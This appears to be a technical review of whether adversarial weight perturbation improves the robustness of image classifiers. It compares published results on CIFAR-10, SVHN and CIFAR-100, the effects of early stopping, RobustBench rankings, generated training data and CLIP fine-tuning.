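With intact weights, SAM improves accuracy but random noise does not, which matches the results for AWP and random noise in adversarial training. SAM is also better when the weights are only slightly corrupted. Random noise is clearly better when the corruption is large, and it works best when the training noise is somewhat larger than the noise expected in use.

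SAM fails at large perturbation sizes because its uphill step is so effective that it quickly steers training into regions where the loss is flat but still high, and the gradients there are too small for the network to keep learning. Starting with no perturbation and increasing it gradually largely avoids this. At a corruption of 0.07, the gradual schedule raised accuracy from 53.6% to 60.2% with SAM and from 61.4% to 65.3% with random noise.

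In simulations of two types of analog memory, the better method again depended on the size of the errors. SAM did better with the more precise type (80.3%, against 79.0% for random noise), but random noise did better with the less precise type (74.0%, against 68.4% for SAM).

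## Whether weight perturbation reliably improves robustness

In 2020, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) appeared to improve test robustness on CIFAR-10 by about ten points and to set a new record on the public leaderboard. Later work confirms that it helps, but most of the ten points come from comparing it with a network that was left to overfit. Compared with a network stopped at its best checkpoint, AWP usually improves robustness by one to three points.

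### The results of 2020

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares plain adversarial training with AWP on three datasets, using a PreActResNet-18, 200 epochs of training and a perturbation size of $\gamma=0.01$. The table gives robust test accuracy under PGD-20.

| Dataset | Limit on the change | Plain, best (%) | AWP, best (%) | Plain, last (%) | AWP, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
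| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 66.87 | 72.57 | 65.03 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 69.15 | 72.69 | 65.93 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 41.33 | 45.60 | 35.27 | 44.66 |

The "best" columns give the highest accuracy that any checkpoint reached on the test images under the test attack. Choosing a checkpoint this way makes both methods look slightly better than they would in practice. The effect is probably small, since Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they chose the checkpoint on held-out images instead. It cannot account for gains of 2.6 to 5.8 points. Standard deviations across five repeated runs were also below 0.4 points.

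The researchers then added AWP to five training methods on CIFAR-10, using Wide ResNets and $\gamma=0.005$. "Pre-training" starts from a network already trained on other images, and RST adds unlabelled images. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone.

| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP (%) | AutoAttack, with AWP (%) | Gain, AutoAttack (points) | Gain, PGD-20 (points) | Gain, SPSA (points) |
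|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 | 2.94 | 2.75 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 3.13 | 2.12 | 3.85 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 2.47 | 4.03 | 3.00 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

These figures also come from the best checkpoint for each attack, so the numbers in one row may belong to different checkpoints. Accuracy on unattacked images changed little, except with RST, where AWP lowered it from 89.69% to 88.25%.

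Some of the AutoAttack gains do not come from a controlled comparison. The 53.08% for TRADES is the leaderboard's figure for a network that the inventors of TRADES published. On RobustBench that network has 84.92% accuracy on unattacked images, but the AWP paper gives 84.65% for TRADES, so its TRADES figures seem to combine two networks. The same mismatch occurs for pre-training (87.11% on RobustBench, 87.89% in the paper). For RST both figures match the published network. In all three cases, the researchers compared their own AWP-trained network with one that someone else had trained without AWP, so any other difference in training would count as part of AWP's gain.

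For plain adversarial training, the researchers used a result for the same architecture as their AWP network, because the leaderboard's network was twice as wide. The comparison is therefore probably the fairest of the five, and its gain of 1.44 points is less than half the gain reported for TRADES.

### Against early stopping

Stutz and colleagues also tested each of their training methods with early stopping. They chose the checkpoint using PGD on 500 test images and measured robust error with AutoAttack on 1,000 other test images.

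| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Robust test error, early stopping (%) | Robust test error, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Weight averaging | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| TRADES | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| AutoAugment | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| AWP | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| SiLU activation | 53.7 | 60.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.6 | 62.8 |
| MART | 54.7 | 61.0 |

With early stopping, AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training falls from 8.5 points to 1.0. Weight averaging does slightly better than AWP, and replacing the activation function does almost as well, but only the additional images make a large difference.

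With 1,000 test images, differences of a point or less could easily be chance. If a network's true error rate is $p$, the standard error of the rate measured on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times0.46}{1000}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

If each network had its own random sample of images, the standard error of the difference between two networks would be about 2.2 points.

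Testing both networks on the same images gives a more precise comparison. Both networks tend to fail on an unusually hard image, which raises both error rates and leaves the difference unchanged. The difference depends only on the images where one network fails and the other doesn't. Suppose that, out of $n$ images, only the plainly trained network fails on $b$ and only the AWP network fails on $c$. The difference in error is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$ when $b$ and $c$ are similar.

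For example, suppose the networks disagree on 100 of the 1,000 images, with $b=55$ and $c=45$. The difference and its standard error are both 1.0 point, so even the paired comparison is inconclusive. The networks could disagree on at most 25 images for a one-point lead to be twice its standard error, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks. With 10,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. Stutz and colleagues' early-stopping results are therefore compatible with both the 1.44-point gain from 2020 and no gain.

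### Raising the peak and preventing the decline

AWP can improve the last checkpoint in two ways. It can raise the highest robustness that the network reaches, and it can reduce the decline afterwards:

$$\text{gain at the last checkpoint}=\text{gain at the best checkpoint}+\text{decline avoided}.$$

The table applies this to the results above and to Yu and colleagues' AutoAttack results for a PreActResNet-18.

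| Experiment | Test attack | Gain at the best checkpoint (points) | Decline avoided (points) | Gain at the last checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP paper, CIFAR-10, L∞ | PGD-20 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| AWP paper, CIFAR-100, L∞ | PGD-20 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| AWP paper, SVHN, L∞ | PGD-20 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| AWP paper, SVHN, L2 | PGD-20 | 5.7 | −3.0 | 2.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L∞ | AutoAttack | 2.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
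| Stutz and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L∞ | AutoAttack | 1.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, about three-quarters or more of the robust accuracy that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) gains at the last checkpoint comes from avoiding the decline late in training. Early stopping avoids the same decline with almost no extra effort, so AWP's accuracy advantage over early stopping is only its gain at the best checkpoint. AWP also makes the choice of checkpoint less important, because robust accuracy hardly falls after its peak.

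SVHN with an L2 limit is an exception. There, the AWP network lost 4.8 points between its best and last checkpoints, while the plain network lost 1.8. AWP raised the peak by 5.7 points but made robust overfitting worse, so keeping an earlier checkpoint can help even with AWP. Stutz and colleagues also found that AWP did not prevent robust overfitting when the weight perturbation was too small.

Other methods can remove the decline too. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its own method with ReBAT, which Wang, Li and colleagues developed from their account of adversarial training as a game. On a PreActResNet-18, ReBAT scored 50.72% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 50.70% at the end of training. The newer method scored 51.00% and 50.71%. Both best scores are slightly above the 49.94% that Yu and colleagues measured for AWP on the same architecture,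 but a difference of about a point between separate experiments is not reliable.

### Stronger attacks

AWP's gains in 2020 held under attacks other than PGD, so they were not an artefact of it. Averaged over the five training methods, they were 2.5 points under PGD-20 and 2.1 under AutoAttack. AWP also improved every method under SPSA, which does not use the network's own gradients and so should have shown little or no improvement if AWP had merely hidden them.

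The PGD gain is still a poor guide to the AutoAttack gain in any single case. The PGD-20 gain was 1.6 points larger than the AutoAttack gain with pre-training, and 1.0 point smaller with MART. On Yu and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, the gain at the best checkpoint was 3.3 points under PGD-20 and 2.0 under AutoAttack.

AWP can also fail to prevent gradient masking. Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES sometimes produces networks that only seem robust, suspected that small-scale ruggedness in the loss was stopping PGD from finding adversarial examples. They added AWP to smooth it out and trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 at each of two values of $\beta$. All twenty showed the problem:

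| $\beta$ | Unattacked (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Mean difference between attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 16.2 | 15.6 |

Without AWP, their stable run at $\beta=3$ scored 24.4% and 20.3% under the same two attacks. AWP therefore raised accuracy under PGD-10 by seven points but left the network about four points less robust under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues suggest that AWP flattens the loss in general but leaves small rugged areas in place. The failure may be limited to low values of $\beta$, since TRADES without AWP was stable at $\beta=6$ in their experiments, but PGD gains from AWP still need checking under AutoAttack.

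### Replications and other datasets

Several other groups have trained networks with and without AWP. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points in Yu and colleagues' experiments and by 3.0 in Jiang and Chiang's. The original paper found a gain of 1.4 points, and Stutz and colleagues found an uncertain 1.0, so a gain of one to three points is likely. The studies used different architectures and training settings, so the size of the gain may actually vary between them.

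*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives indirect evidence, from a Wide ResNet, that weight perturbation improves robustness. Its regulariser, SDI, did marginally worse than AWP under AutoAttack when each was added to plain adversarial training. Using both beat AWP alone by 2.79%, and therefore beat SDI alone by slightly more. The combination computes the weight perturbation from the SDI term, so the result supports perturbing the weights but not specifically AWP's original form.

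On SVHN, the original gain of 5.8 points under PGD-20 is close to the 5.6 points that Jiang and Chiang found under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, they found a gain of 2.3 points. In another CIFAR-100 comparison on RobustBench, a Wide ResNet using a different group's method, learnable boundary guided adversarial training, scored 31.20% with AWP and 29.33% without, a gain of 1.9 points. This comparison isn't exact either, because the network without AWP used a slightly smaller attack limit, 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314).

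Comparison tables in later papers are less useful as replications because they often copy AWP's results. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 46.26% under AutoAttack for its own Wide ResNet trained with plain adversarial training, but copies the 54.04% for AWP from the original paper. This gives a gain of 7.8 points, more than five times the gain in the original comparison, almost entirely because the new baseline is 6.3 points below the original baseline.

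### What the leading models use now

AWP ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, both with and without additional data. By April 2026, its two CIFAR-10 networks ranked 33rd and 56th on RobustBench, with AutoAttack accuracies of 60.04% and 56.17%. RobustBench confirms these accuracies for the finished networks but does not retrain them.

Most of the progress since then has come from data. Among networks with AWP's architecture, a Wide ResNet of depth 34 and width 10, the best entry without extra or generated images reaches 58.04%, only 1.9 points more than TRADES with AWP. Entries with a larger architecture, WideResNet-70-16, show how much generated images can add:

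| Generated images in training | Unattacked (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million, from a newer generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The four entries come from different papers and differ in more than their data, but a rise of 13.6 points is much larger than any gain from AWP. The newer generator did better with half as many images, so image quality matters as well as quantity. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, produced those images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures in a series of steps. On CIFAR-100 the same approach reached 42.67%, compared with 28.86% for the network in the 2020 AWP paper.

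*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) extended the training code of Wang, Pang and colleagues and used 300 million generated images. Its network still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modified version of this network, scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduces this to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy found, so MeanSparse ranks below the unmodified network.

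All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench rely on generated images, either directly or through a network that someone else trained on them. RobustBench's notes on these entries mention ensembles and added components but not weight perturbation. The notes are short and don't cover all of the training, so some of the models may use weight perturbation. A model's rank also depends on its whole training recipe, so rank alone doesn't isolate the effect of any one part.

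According to Bunzel, the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries under the 8/255 limit date from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods have to be judged from their own papers. Two methods from 2026 improve on strong networks by other means. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to match the internal features of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, keeps the body of an existing network and replaces its final layer with one that compares distances between features. This raised the robust accuracy of the Bartoldson network from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its accuracy on unattacked images from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer makes gradients unreliable, so the evaluation used a specially designed attack. The unmodified network scored slightly higher under that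 attack than under AutoAttack, so the 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

### Does AWP still help when data are plentiful?

AWP may help less when there are additional training images, because these narrow the gap by themselves. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment with unlabelled images, the gap was only 5.7 points and there was no decline for AWP to prevent. AWP narrows the gap partly by preventing a close fit to the training images. A network that has to fit hundreds of millions of images may instead be limited by its robustness on those images, which AWP could make worse. Xu and Zhang already saw signs on ordinary CIFAR-10 that AWP penalises curvature so strongly that the network underfits.

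The results for RST fit this expectation. AWP's gain was the smallest of the five, at 0.52 points under AutoAttack, and it reduced accuracy by 1.4 points on unattacked images and by 1.7 points under the single-step attack. But AWP still improved accuracy under every stronger attack. The network without AWP came from another group, so differences in training could partly explain the small gain. We also cannot infer from one method with about half a million extra images what happens with 50 or 300 million.

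The evidence for weight averaging with additional data is somewhat better. RobustBench lists two networks from one paper with the same architecture, both trained with extra data. The averaged one has 62.54% robust accuracy, against 61.56% for the other, and is also 0.7 points more accurate on unattacked images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that augmenting the training images considerably improves robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging, although earlier studies had found that augmentation did not help. Averaging may therefore help more with varied data than its gain on the standard training set suggests. This doesn't carry over to AWP because averaging, unlike AWP, reduces the scatter of the weights without making the training images harder to fit.

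A direct test would be to train the same network on the same generated images with and without AWP, retuning the perturbation size for the larger dataset. The size that works best on 50,000 images could easily be too large for 50 million.

### Scaling limits

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the scale of training. The predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, so more data will not produce perfect robustness. They judge it impractical to improve greatly on their own result by scale alone.

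Part of that limit comes from the test itself, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. After showing people the attacked images that fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90% for this reason. No change to training, including AWP, can legitimately recover accuracy on those images. The gap between 74% and 90% still leaves room for better training methods.

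### Transformers and vision-language models

The evidence above comes from convolutional networks. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their robust accuracies range from 56.14% to 57.58%, but all three come from one paper and differ in size, so they can't be used to compare training with and without AWP.

Chopra and colleagues tested their weight perturbation for the image-text model CLIP by fine-tuning a transformer version of it on ImageNet. Their ablation adds the parts of their method, GRACE, one at a time:

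| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, unattacked (%) | Shifted data, unattacked (%) | Adversarial score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.8 | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| Feature alignment only | 72.0 | 56.5 | 8.6 |
| Weight perturbation, same in every layer | 71.0 | 53.0 | 17.2 |
| Weight perturbation, adapted to each layer | 72.5 | 54.0 | 22.2 |
| Full method | 74.2 | 57.0 | 22.4 |

Ordinary adversarial training could account for all of the rise in adversarial score from 8.2% without regularisation to 17.2% with weight perturbation. The loss term that perturbs the weights also attacks the images, while the version without regularisation has no adversarial training, so the comparison combines the effects of adversarial training and weight perturbation.

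A fairer comparison is with adversarial fine-tuning that does not perturb the weights. One such method, TeCoA, scored 22.5% when trained with the same kind of small additions to CLIP's weights, against 22.4% for GRACE. GRACE was much more accurate on unattacked ImageNet images, at 74.2% compared with 60.0%, so its advantage is in preserving ordinary accuracy. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from perturbing the weights and how much from feature alignment.

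The adversarial score also measures more than robustness to attacks. It matches the mean of four accuracies, three under attack and one on unattacked photographs that standard models often misclassify. CLIP without fine-tuning scores 8.8% despite having almost no accuracy under attack. Averaging only the three attacked accuracies gives 22.4% for GRACE and 22.6% for PMG-AFT, another adversarial fine-tuning method. The evaluation used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, so running all four could lower all of these figures.

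The improvement from 17.2% to 22.2% is more informative about weight perturbation, because both versions attack the images. It suggests that how the perturbation is divided between layers matters in a large model, but it does not establish that perturbing the weights is better than not perturbing them.

### Gains by condition

The table below gives AWP's gain in robust accuracy over similar training without it. The confidence ratings reflect the number of independent experiments, the strength of the attack and how well the baselines match.

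| Condition | Gain (points) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last checkpoint, no early stopping | 8 to 10 | High; three groups agree, two of them using AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training at its best | 1 to 3 under AutoAttack | High that there is a gain, moderate for its size |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES or MART | About 3 under AutoAttack | Moderate; the TRADES baseline is another group's network |
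| SVHN, best checkpoint | 5 to 6 | Moderate to high; two groups agree |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 to 3.5 | Moderate; TRADES with a low $\beta$ can show a false gain under PGD |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | About 0.5 under AutoAttack | Low; one experiment with an unmatched baseline |
| Tens of millions of generated images | Unknown | No matched comparison |
| Fine-tuning CLIP | About 0 over other adversarial fine-tuning | Low; the methods differ in several ways |
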